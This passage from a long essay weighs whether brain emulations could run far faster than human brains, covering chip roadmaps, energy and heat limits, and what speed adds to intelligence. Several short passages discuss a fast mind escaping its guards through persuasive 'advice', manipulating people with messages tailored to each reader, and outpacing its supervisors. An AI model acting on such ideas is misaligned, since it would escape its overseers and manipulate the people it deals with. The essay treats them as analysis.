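Names such as "2 nanometre" and "N2" no longer describe anything that an engineer could measure on a chip. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that the size of a standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic circuits, is a better guide. Imec, a Belgian research centre, publishes a roadmap that much of the chip industry follows. It expects the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, which largely sets a cell's width, to fall from 48 nanometres today to 39 in 2038. It expects the cell's height to fall from 132 nanometres to 50. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of area:

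2026: 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometres

2038: 39 × 50 = 1,950 square nanometres

Logic would become about 3.2 times denser in 12 years, compared with 64 times if density doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the distance between gates will stay at 42 nanometres from about 2030 to 2036, so most of the later gains must come from stacking transistors. In June 2026, IBM announced a stacked design that fits 666 million transistors into a square millimetre, as *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* reported.

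The density of memory on processor chips has improved even less. Dave Lammers, a technology journalist, reported that the N2 process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. The company's much older N5 process had a density of 32.

The energy per operation is falling slowly too. It depends on the square of the voltage, and Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* noted that chipmakers have struggled to get below 0.7 volts. TSMC plans to follow N2 with a process called A14 in 2028. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* says A14 will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed.

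Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that ordinary chips could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as the chips of the time. If every generation took three years and cut energy use by 30%, reaching that limit would take about 45 years. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that progress in scaling, power and cost has "slowed to a crawl".

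### The power a fast brain would need

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules for each second of thought. A machine that used the same energy for the same work would also need 20 joules per second of brain time, whatever its speed. Its power would therefore rise in step with its speed:

20 watts × 1,000,000 = 20 megawatts

In 2011 Cannell guessed that an artificial cortex running a million times faster than the brain would need about one megawatt. That guess assumes the machine is 20 times more efficient than the brain.

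Graphics chips are far less efficient. The 20,000 H100s in djbinder's estimate draw up to 700 watts each, or 14 megawatts in total, to run one brain in roughly real time. The total is an upper figure for a machine of that size, because many of the chips are there only for their memory and would often be idle. The arithmetic for event-driven updating, 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, would occupy only about 4,800 H100s, drawing 3.3 megawatts. But a model that kept all its synapses would need at least 44,000 H100s just to store them, and those could draw 31 megawatts.

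| Machine | Real time | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a brain | 20 watts | 20 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| H100s, arithmetic only | 3.3 megawatts | 3.3 gigawatts | 3.3 terawatts |
| 20,000 H100s at full power | 14 megawatts | 14 gigawatts | 14 terawatts |
| H100 arithmetic made 200 times more efficient | 17 kilowatts | 17 megawatts | 17 gigawatts |

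The columns for higher speeds show only what the power would be if energy per operation stayed the same. H100s couldn't reach those speeds because of the delays between chips. Fourteen terawatts is several times the world's electricity generation, so a million-fold speed-up is impossible at today's efficiency, whatever the budget. Even at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, a detailed digital model would need gigawatts. The million-fold claim therefore depends on hardware about as efficient as a brain.

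With such hardware, the electricity would be cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 megawatts costs $2,000 an hour, and in that hour the emulation would live through 114 years. The 14-megawatt machine would use $1,400 of electricity for each hour of thought. If its chips cost $30,000 each and lasted five years, they would add about $13,700 an hour. At these prices, a builder would save more by using fewer chips than by finding cheaper power.

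### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum price for erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without using the old value. Two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics forbids the total number of possible states from shrinking, so the surroundings have to take up the difference as heat. The minimum, called Landauer's limit, is:

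energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell argues that an ordinary working computer must use much more energy than this, and that the brain is already close to the practical minimum.

- **Reliability.** A bit held with roughly the minimum energy ends up wrong almost half the time. Five times the energy reduces the error rate to about 1%, and 50 times reduces it to about one in 10<sup>25</sup>.
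- **Wires.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which has to pay for the bit again. That gives about 100 femtojoules (10<sup>−13</sup> joules) to move a bit one millimetre, or 10 with low voltages and error correction. Real chips use similar amounts.
- **Synapses.** A synapse does something like an analogue multiplication. To match the precision of 8-bit numbers, it needs about 100,000 charged particles, and each of them costs energy.

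Cannell estimates that the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt and its synapses 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which is within about a factor of ten of that estimate. On this view, the brain is slow because it runs a huge memory on little power. A machine using the same power could run much faster only if it had much less memory.

Cannell doesn't conclude that a fast brain is impossible. An artificial brain with parts as efficient as a biological brain's would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times biological speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. The 10-megawatt figure is ten times the 2011 guess.

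### Does a bit have to cost so much?

The essay led to a prize contest for the best technical criticism. A writer who posts as DaemonicSigil had already objected to all three parts in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Holding a bit reliably in place takes a lot of energy, but a computer could in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Moving a bit need not use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A machine can also multiply digitally, and the theoretical minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version.

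Cannell replied that the estimates apply to conventional computers, which discard the energy in each bit. A "reversible" computer would recover that energy, but nobody knows how to build a practical one. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) records Wolpert's view that statistical physicists mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, made a more practical objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage:

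(500 ÷ 0.7)<sup>2</sup> = about 510,000

Wires therefore use roughly half a million times more energy than they need to. Laboratories have tried several remedies, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches. Byrnes thinks some are sound in principle but doesn't expect them to reach commercial chips soon.

Another contestant tested Cannell's minimum for wires against a real 100-metre coaxial cable. With an input of 1 watt, the cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat and could carry about 160 billion bits a second. That works out at 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules. The cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, but it shows that Cannell's minimum comes from engineering, not physics. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, reported becoming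 much more sceptical of them.

The critics have the stronger argument about physics. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) also records a physicist's opinion that the brain is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell's claims about the chips that factories can make are better supported. Erdil, one of the prizewinners, co-wrote the estimate that ordinary chips can still improve 200-fold, which isn't far above Cannell's range of 10 to 100.

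This long dispute matters less for a fast emulation than it might seem, because a company can buy a power station's output, far more energy than a living brain can get from food. Even a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need only $2 of electricity an hour to run in real time.

### Getting the heat out

Heat is a harder problem to solve with money. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized machine running at gigahertz rates would give off about 10<sup>9</sup> watts per square metre of surface and, without cooling, would get hotter than the surface of the sun. A real machine would be cooled, but the cooling system would have to remove heat about 1,000 times as concentrated as in a modern graphics chip.

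Spreading the machine out lowers its power density but also limits its speed, because signals take longer to cross it. At a graphics chip's limit of about a megawatt per square metre, 20 megawatts needs 20 square metres of silicon, or a square sheet about 4.5 metres across. The greatest speed-up is 300,000 divided by the machine's width in metres, so a sheet this wide limits it to about 67,000.

A slower machine produces less heat and can be smaller. The two limits meet at a speed-up of about 165,000, where the machine draws 3.3 megawatts and is 1.8 metres across. To go faster, engineers would have to cool the chips better, make them more efficient than a brain or fold the sheet. Five hundred sheets 20 centimetres square would provide the 20 square metres, but each sheet and its coolant could be only 0.4 millimetres thick if the stack were to fit into a 20-centimetre cube.

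Even assuming hardware as efficient as a brain, these calculations give a maximum speed-up of less than a million. A speed-up of 1,000 is well within that limit and would produce only 20 kilowatts of heat.

### Gains without smaller transistors

Computing inside memory reduces the energy used to move data. By Cannell's figures, moving one bit 3 centimetres from a graphics chip's memory to its processor takes about 3 picojoules (3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> joules). Event-driven updating in real time moves 11 petabytes a second, so the transfers would use about 260 kilowatts. Keeping the synapse data in place would save most of that, but the detailed model also uses about 3 megawatts to compute its neurons' equations. Saving that too would require either circuits that physically imitate neurons, like those in analogue neuromorphic chips, or proof that simpler neuron models are good enough.

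Area is another constraint, because 3.5 petabytes of on-chip memory would cover about 735 square metres at N2's density. Imec's roadmap projects that memory in the layer beneath the processor will reach 300 megabits per square millimetre by about 2041, which would reduce the area to 93 square metres. Memristors would take up far less space if manufacturers could mass-produce reliable ones.

Stacking chips shortens the distance between memory and processor. TSMC (2026) plans to stack A14 chips on one another from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections between layers as in its N2 stacks. Heat limits how many layers can be stacked, because each extra layer of logic adds heat and makes the layers below harder to cool. Memory runs cooler, so it is easier to stack.

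Larger packages let more chips communicate without going through a network. TSMC expects to make one in 2028 with about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. With the 36-gigabyte stacks that Nvidia's B300 uses, each package would hold 720 gigabytes, and the 3.5-petabyte brain model would need about 4,900 of them, compared with 12,200 B300s. TSMC also plans a 2029 system the size of a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that factories cut into chips. Either product would keep more of the brain's short connections inside one package, but thousands of packages would still have to exchange spikes.

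Optical links would help with that traffic. TSMC reports that building the optical parts into a chip's package doubles their power efficiency and cuts their delay tenfold, compared with a plug-in module. If a whole network hop became ten times faster, the speed-up limit for neighbouring chips would rise from 93 to about 930. The real gain would be smaller, because switches and other electronics cause part of the delay. Light is also of little use for the short connections within a chip, because its wavelength is about 1,000 times too large.

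Chips could become cheaper once transistors stop shrinking. Much of the price of an advanced processor covers research and factories that become outdated within a few years. If transistors stopped improving, a factory could make the same chip for decades. Brain models would suit such long production runs because they repeat a few kinds of circuit billions of times. Cheaper chips would make it easier to afford one emulation or many copies, but they wouldn't make any single copy faster.

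### Chips with a language model built in

The largest measured gain comes from building a chip for a single neural network. In February 2026 Taalas, a Toronto start-up, introduced the HC1, which has the weights (connection strengths) of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. Taalas reports that it produces more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Notebookcheck cites a figure of 353 for Nvidia's B200, which makes the HC1 about 48 times faster. The HC1's transistors aren't especially advanced, since TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process that is several generations old.

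The HC1 weakens one of Erdil's objections to the speed argument. At 17,000 tokens a second, it takes 59 microseconds per token. The model has 32 layers, so each layer takes about 1.8 microseconds, even though it includes several multiplications that must run in sequence. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for a single multiplication. An emulation that advances in 0.1-millisecond steps could run at most 22 times faster than real time if each step took that long, and about 54 times faster if each step took as long as an HC1 layer. This is good evidence that dedicated circuits can avoid some of the delays of general-purpose chips, but the limit is still far below a million times real time.

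The chip is also compact, with 8 billion weights and 53 billion transistors in 815 square millimetres. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, whereas Cannell had estimated that a precise digital multiplication might take hundreds of thousands. A weight that never changes can be built into the circuit's layout, so the chip doesn't need to store it in rewritable memory or fetch it. At the same density, 170 trillion synapses would need about 21,000 chips covering 17 square metres.

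Its energy use is promising too. *Hardwired* gives the card's power as about 200 watts:

200 watts ÷ (8 billion weights × 17,000 tokens per second) = 1.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> joules per use of a weight

If a brain's 170 trillion synapses each received one spike a second, and each spike took as much energy as one use of a weight on the HC1, emulating the synapses in real time would take about 250 watts. That is only 12 times what the whole brain uses. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the neurons, the routing of spikes and the power that idle circuits leak. An H100 uses about the same energy per multiplication when its matrix circuits are fully busy, but it has to share each weight among hundreds of users to work this efficiently, while the HC1 can do so for one.

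Llama's connections are much easier to build into a chip than a brain's because they form dense, regular grids and the whole model fits on one chip. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, its signals arrive after different delays, and its emulation would have to run across thousands of chips. For a larger model, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights spread over many chips, Taalas estimates a speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user, but *Taalas HC1* notes that this figure comes from a simulation.

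Learning is the more serious obstacle. CNX Software (2026) reports that users can change how much text the model processes at once and add low-rank adapters, which are small sets of adjustable numbers that modify the output of the fixed weights. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might have 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the grid. With an adapter, a language model can learn a new style or task. A living brain can change its synapses one by one and grow new ones, and nobody knows whether an adapter could hold what a person learns in a lifetime.

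A builder could instead make the original wiring permanent and store each synapse's later changes in ordinary memory. At one byte per synapse, the changes would take up 170 terabytes, or about 36 square metres of on-chip memory at N2's density. The machine would then be three times the size of the fixed version, and it would lose part of its advantage in speed and energy because it would have to read the changes whenever a spike arrived. It would also need circuits to apply the learning rules and a way to add new connections after the chips were made.

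Making new chips to record what the emulation had learned would be too slow. If a replacement took two months to manufacture, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain would wait 167 subjective years for it.

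## Whether a faster human mind would be a greater intelligence

Even if engineers built a human emulation that ran thousands of times faster than a brain, the speed argument would still need its fifth premise, that such a mind would be a superior general intelligence. Supporters point to how much a person could do with a thousand extra years. Critics reply that the same person could never solve some problems, however long they worked, and that much of discovery consists of waiting for the results of experiments and observations.

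### Three kinds of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in a 2014 book of that name. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, whether or not it is faster at everything else.

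In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo follow Bostrom in requiring a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every current system across many general fields, so an ordinary company or university wouldn't qualify.

A fast enough emulation is a speed superintelligence by definition, but it may or may not be able to solve a problem that no living person could.

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's illustration that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are right if only thinking takes time. A four-year doctorate lasts about 35,000 hours, so the slower emulation would finish it in three and a half. Bostrom also imagines this emulation watching a friend's teacup fall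 for several hours, which is a slight exaggeration. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem to last an hour and a quarter to that mind.

### More time to think

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level, because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would behave roughly as the original did. He uses "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and assumes that speeding up a system without any other relevant change does not make it more intelligent. On that assumption, speeding up an emulation is not enough to turn it into AI+, so Chalmers needs a further premise that human-level AI will soon lead to AI+.

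Fast emulations might still shorten the wait by doing the research. Chalmers describes an extreme version called the speed explosion, which Yudkowsky summarised in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years, and machines do the design work, each doubling also halves the time until the next one:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

On paper, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this, but manufacturing time would slow the growth much earlier. If each generation of chips also took three months to make, however fast its designers thought, ten doublings would take about six and a half years. Each later doubling would still take at least three months, so growth would be steady rather than explosive.

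In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) came to doubt that faster hardware would be a key factor in machines improving themselves, because chip factories take so long to pay off and the speed of a single processor had barely risen since 2004.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties intelligence to speed more closely than Chalmers does. *Fast Thinking* (Dennett, 1987) replies to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who understands no Chinese answers questions in the language by following a program's rules by hand. Dennett argues that a system has to work out what matters in a changing world in time to do something about it. A mind that needs a century to notice a falling rock isn't intelligent in any practical sense. This is a good argument for a minimum speed, though a brain that is fast enough for falling rocks may be too slow for a stock exchange.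 It gives no reason to think that a mind already fast enough for its surroundings becomes more intelligent by going faster.

History is better evidence for the fifth premise. Yudkowsky argues that the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is mostly time. People's brains have hardly changed, but discoveries had to come one after another, because nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. For the same reason, he points out, Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast. He argues that science as a whole gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists.

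A 1999 online chess match is a small example of how poorly many people's intelligence can combine. Garry Kasparov played a team that more than 50,000 people joined at some point, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played much better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the example considerably.

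A fast emulation would have the extra time that those scientists lack. But the thousand years between the two centuries also included billions of lives and a huge number of experiments, which one person with a thousand years and a library would not have had.

### The dog mind

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the classic objection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asks whether a dog whose brain had been sped up enormously would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living", and assumes it wouldn't unless someone also rewired the dog. On this view, a sped-up human mind has only "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be as far from human thought as human thought is from a dog's.

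The objection refutes the claim that speed always produces insight. It also applies to people unless they have passed some threshold that dogs haven't. Yudkowsky discusses a strong version of this idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Computer science suggests something similar, since any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs given enough time and memory.

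Yudkowsky isn't convinced that anyone could understand any subject given enough time. Some people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could calculate by hand every step in the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, who understood it very well. They would end up with a written description of someone who understood linear algebra, but still wouldn't understand it themselves. The same would be true of an immortal mouse that could follow the rules of the calculation.

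This shows that being able to carry out any computation isn't the same as being able to understand anything. It doesn't show that the unsolved problems of science are as far beyond people as algebra is beyond a dog. Unlike dogs, people write down what they learn and build on it, so their knowledge grows over the centuries. Yudkowsky also notes that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within human powers of abstraction, but that is weak evidence, because nobody would have imagined a technology beyond those powers.

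Vinge thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He expected that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom within a few years of subjective time, which would be a couple of minutes for the guards.

### A year every 30 seconds

Cannell's 2011 essay describes such a life. A subjective year passes every 30 seconds, so everything outside the emulation, including its computers, seems to run a million times slower. A gigahertz processor seems to tick only a thousand times a second. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a companion essay, compares watching someone walk to work with watching grass grow, though the walker would move faster than grass grows, covering about five millimetres in a subjective hour.

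| Event | Clock time | Subjective time at 1,000× | Subjective time at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tick of a gigahertz processor | 1 nanosecond | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
| Compiling a small program | 30 seconds | 8 hours | 1 year |
| A conversation with a person | 10 minutes | 1 week | 19 years |
| Delivery of a custom-made protein | 3 days | 8 years | 8,200 years |

Cannell concludes that a mind in this position would be bad at most things people expect of a superintelligence. It couldn't usefully design a processor or simulate a protein. Copying itself onto ordinary computers would take hundreds of subjective years of programming and produce one copy that thought at normal human speed.

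Writing would suffer much less. A 10-gigabit internet connection would feel like 10 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of an early-1990s dial-up modem, but that is plenty for text. The emulation could master one field after another by reading. If it wrote a book every subjective year, it would finish about a million books in a calendar year. Cannell therefore thinks its best strategy would be to persuade people with messages written for each reader.

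The weak point in that plan is how slowly people read. Someone who took eight hours to read one of the books would then have 900 more to read. The emulation could avoid this problem by sending personal messages to a great many people at once, but it would then have to wait subjective decades to learn how each of them had reacted. Persuasion usually involves adjusting to the other person's replies, and the emulation would have very few chances to do so, despite having ample time to plan each message.

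Several readers of the essay thought Cannell had made the mind's computers too slow. They argued that a society that could build a brain out of fast parallel chips could use the same chips to build fast parallel computers, and that an emulation with centuries to spare could write software for them. It could also keep many terminals busy at once and do the work of a whole programming team without having to coordinate with anyone. These are fair points for any job that divides into parts, but a program whose steps have to run in order would still seem very slow to the emulation.

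Other readers worried about the mind's sanity. One expected that dealing with people at that speed would be slow enough to drive someone insane, and another asked how many programmers would accept months at a slow terminal in what amounted to solitary confinement. A defender answered that it was easy to spend entire days writing without human contact. This isn't much of an answer, because the mind could be alone for centuries. Nobody has any evidence about how a human mind would cope with a thousand years alone.

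A better answer is that the operator could pause the emulation or slow it down whenever it had to wait. A ten-minute conversation at normal speed would then feel like ten minutes, but the emulation could have done 19 years of thinking in that time at full speed. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that a mind which dealt with the outside world properly would have to spend nearly all its time slowed down. The other remedy is to give the emulation company. Cannell imagined a small population of minds growing up together, but each of them would need its own hardware.

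A fast mind might also wear out. Vinge guessed that one would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", which at a million-fold speed-up is tens of thousands of subjective years. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to become too set in their ways to compete after a few subjective centuries. At the same speed-up, 300 subjective years would pass in about two and a half hours of outside time. The operator could restart the emulation from an earlier saved state, but it would lose whatever it had learned since then.

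### How much of the work is thinking

The table of delays suggests a simple way to estimate what speed is worth. Let f be the fraction of a task that consists of thinking, and s the speed-up factor. Only the thinking gets faster, so:

total gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. For a task that is 90% thinking, a million-fold speed-up gives:

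1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000,000) = 10.0

The remaining 10% takes as long as it ever did, so the whole task can't become more than ten times faster.

| Fraction of the task that is thinking | Gain at 10× | Gain at 1,000× | Gain at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 99.9999% | 10 | 999 | 500,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first factor of ten or a hundred in speed. If 1% of the time on Bostrom's four-year thesis was spent waiting for books, data or a supervisor, the emulation would need about two weeks instead of an afternoon. A four-year project would get even half the benefit of a million-fold speed-up only if it included no more than about two minutes of waiting.

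Very few kinds of work are limited almost entirely by the speed of thought. Pure mathematics is the best candidate, and Yudkowsky describes it as limited only by how fast mathematicians think. Philosophy, fiction and the analysis of a chess position are similar. Software is in between, because programmers have to run and test what they write. Particle physics and astronomy are at the other end, because researchers have to wait for accelerators and telescopes. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time".

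Yudkowsky nevertheless argues that thinking is the bottleneck in most research, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, laboratories would keep them running overnight, as they do with particle accelerators. This is a good point, but it supports only a modest gain. Instruments that now run for eight hours a day could run for at most three times as long, and those that run for one hour a day could run for at most 24 times as long. After that, a laboratory staffed by fast emulations would have to wait for its equipment, as astronomers do.

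The formula also assumes that the emulation would do the task the same way a person does, but in practice it would rearrange the work. It could spend subjective years choosing the most informative experiment, and learn more from data others had already collected. Yudkowsky suggests that critics picture a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, doing everything it can to get faster tools, rather than a lonely spirit trapped in a statue. Investors would help it get them. So far, nobody has had much reason to build robots that move a thousand times faster than a person, because slow human brains would still have limited the pace of the work.

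Yudkowsky admits that new instruments take a long time to build, and that this could hold a fast mind back for a while. In 2013 he hoped a fast mind could get around this because some problems would need only thought. His example was predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which might lead very soon to molecular machines that could build almost anything. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but molecular machines of that kind have not followed. The example was half right, because computation alone replaced years of laboratory work on one step, but the later steps still needed a laboratory.

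### Ten bits per second

People feel that their thoughts run far ahead of what they can say or type. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that this is an illusion and that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. They take a fast typist as an example. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

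Fast fingers wouldn't help much, because people take in information slowly. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspect it first, and one record holder took about 5.5 seconds to absorb one of 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, or roughly 12 bits a second. Memory champions absorb between 5 and 18 bits a second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits a second into the nervous system.

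The estimate depends on what counts as behaviour. Zheng and Meister treat small differences in how a typist strikes the keys as noise, because they don't affect the text. Reproducing every movement of the typist's hands would require a much higher rate. As a measure of deliberate choices, though, the estimate stays near 10 bits a second across very different tasks.

An emulation running a million times faster than a human brain would make choices at about 10 million bits a second. At about one bit of choice per character, it would write 10 million characters a second. Text files typically use eight bits for each character, so sending its writing would take about 80 million bits a second, which a good home broadband connection can carry. Human reading speed would limit its communication more than the connection would, because a million people would have to read continuously to keep up.

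Zheng and Meister also ask why people can follow only one train of thought at a time, when the senses handle millions of signals in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A faster brain would still have this limit, but the limit would matter less. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed could take part in 1,000 conversations by giving each a thousandth of its attention in turn, though it would have to remember them all with a human memory. Taking turns wouldn't be enough for a problem that required holding 1,000 ideas in mind at once and noticing how they fit together. The ability to do that is one plausible way a better mind would differ from a faster one.

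### An economy of different speeds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Most ems are copies of about 1,000 unusually productive people. Owners can run their ems at any speed they are willing to pay for, and the typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a person.

Hanson's ems use speed mainly to coordinate. Managers run fast so that they can keep track of more people, and programmers run fast so that a small team could spend its subjective lifetimes building a single software system. Ems cluster into speed classes, each about eight times faster than the one below, so that they can work with others at their own pace. Faster ems have higher status, but because anyone can buy speed, ems impress one another more with clever talk than with fast talk, much as Chalmers's distinction between speed and intelligence would suggest.

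Speed also limits how far apart ems can live and still converse naturally. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit is 15 kilometres, because a signal at the speed of light takes 100 microseconds to travel that far and back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. At a million times human speed, the limit falls to 15 metres.

Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce new workers as quickly as they produce machines. He says the speed of the ems should not add much to growth. The ems might not find the growth remarkable, because if the economy doubled every three weeks, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 57 subjective years for each doubling.

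Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, but this doesn't hold on today's chips. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em at half speed needs half as much computation but just as much memory, so slowing it down saves very little once memory is the main expense. Speeding an em up is disproportionately expensive because of the delays between chips, which mean that using fifty times as many chips would make it only about four times faster. Most employers would therefore choose more workers over faster ones on such hardware.

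### What compressed time is good for

Speed is valuable even if it adds nothing to intelligence. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), reviews what people gain and lose when computation takes less time. The simplest gain is more work per hour. Another is that results arrive before they are needed. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them. A weather forecast that takes an hour to calculate is valuable, but the same forecast would be worthless if it took years. These gains often come suddenly, when a system passes a speed threshold. For example, computers could plan a car's route long before they were fast enough to steer it.

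Sandberg also reports Bostrom's argument that most discoveries would be made eventually, so the value of making one is the value of having it earlier. By that measure, a fast emulation that proved a theorem 20 years before anyone else would have contributed 20 years' use of the theorem. That contribution could be enormously valuable even if the proof involved no idea beyond human reach.

Some of the drawbacks of speed come from the physical world. A sensor that samples light a million times faster collects a millionth as much light per sample, so a fast mind would see a dim, noisy picture unless the scene were very bright. Large machines also respond slowly to commands. Hanson's ems deal with this by using tiny bodies, about a millimetre tall at 1,000 times human speed.

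The other problems affect whoever is slower. The slowest participant limits the speed of any exchange, so fast systems have a reason to deal mainly with each other rather than with people. Competition makes this worse when the fastest wins everything, because safety checks take time. Supervisors would also struggle to keep up with an emulation's development. If it ran at a million times human speed, a supervisor who checked on it once a minute would find it about two years older each time. Sandberg argues that people and organisations can absorb only so much change at once before they become something else.

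The quality of a fast decision depends on the information behind it. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur war of 1973, and oil prices jumped because traders took it for news. Automated systems react in milliseconds, which leaves no time to check. An emulation running at a million times human speed would have had nearly three subjective hours in every ten milliseconds, enough time to notice that the message referred to 1973. A missile warning is a harder case, because a missile takes only about five minutes to fly from Islamabad to Delhi. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as about three and a half days. It could spend those days reviewing the same few radar readings, but it couldn't make the next one arrive sooner.

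## Emulations compared with AI that is not copied from a brain

Emulation once looked like a plausible route to the first human-level machine intelligence, but it no longer does. Most people who work on brain emulation think a human one is decades away, while AI companies already sell systems that are not copied from a brain and can answer expert-level questions in many fields. An emulation might still offer things that other AI can't, but probably not fast thought that is cheap to run.

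### Which would come first

In 2008 emulation was attractive because its progress could be measured. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that it had a well-defined goal, which engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology. They saw no clear way to measure how far researchers were from success in artificial intelligence.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) turned this into a forecast. The model generated 100,000 random futures, each with its own date for three requirements:

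arrival of emulation = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Sandberg drew the level of detail at random from around level 5, set a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, and assumed that serious research would begin within the following 30 years. A quarter of the successful simulated futures had a human emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had one before 2040. These dates assume that emulation is possible, and Sandberg warned that the inputs were personal guesses.

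Emulations could also become very fast in the model if computers keep improving while scanning or neuroscience catches up. Scanning or neuroscience arrived last in 43% of the futures, and in the most extreme quarter of those, $1 million could run billions of emulations, or perhaps a few extremely fast ones. But in the model's median future, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> instructions a second by 2100. An H100 bought for $30,000 gives about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second per dollar, so chips would have to improve more than 10<sup>17</sup>-fold. Ho and colleagues expect the energy efficiency of ordinary chips to improve at most 200-fold, which makes the extreme cases very hard to believe.

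More recent forecasts give similar dates. Schons suggests about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. Both depend on first emulating a small animal such as a fly or a larval zebrafish, which the Allen Institute reports could take three to eight years. Schons allows that the costs could be ten times higher and that human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving as late as the end of the century.

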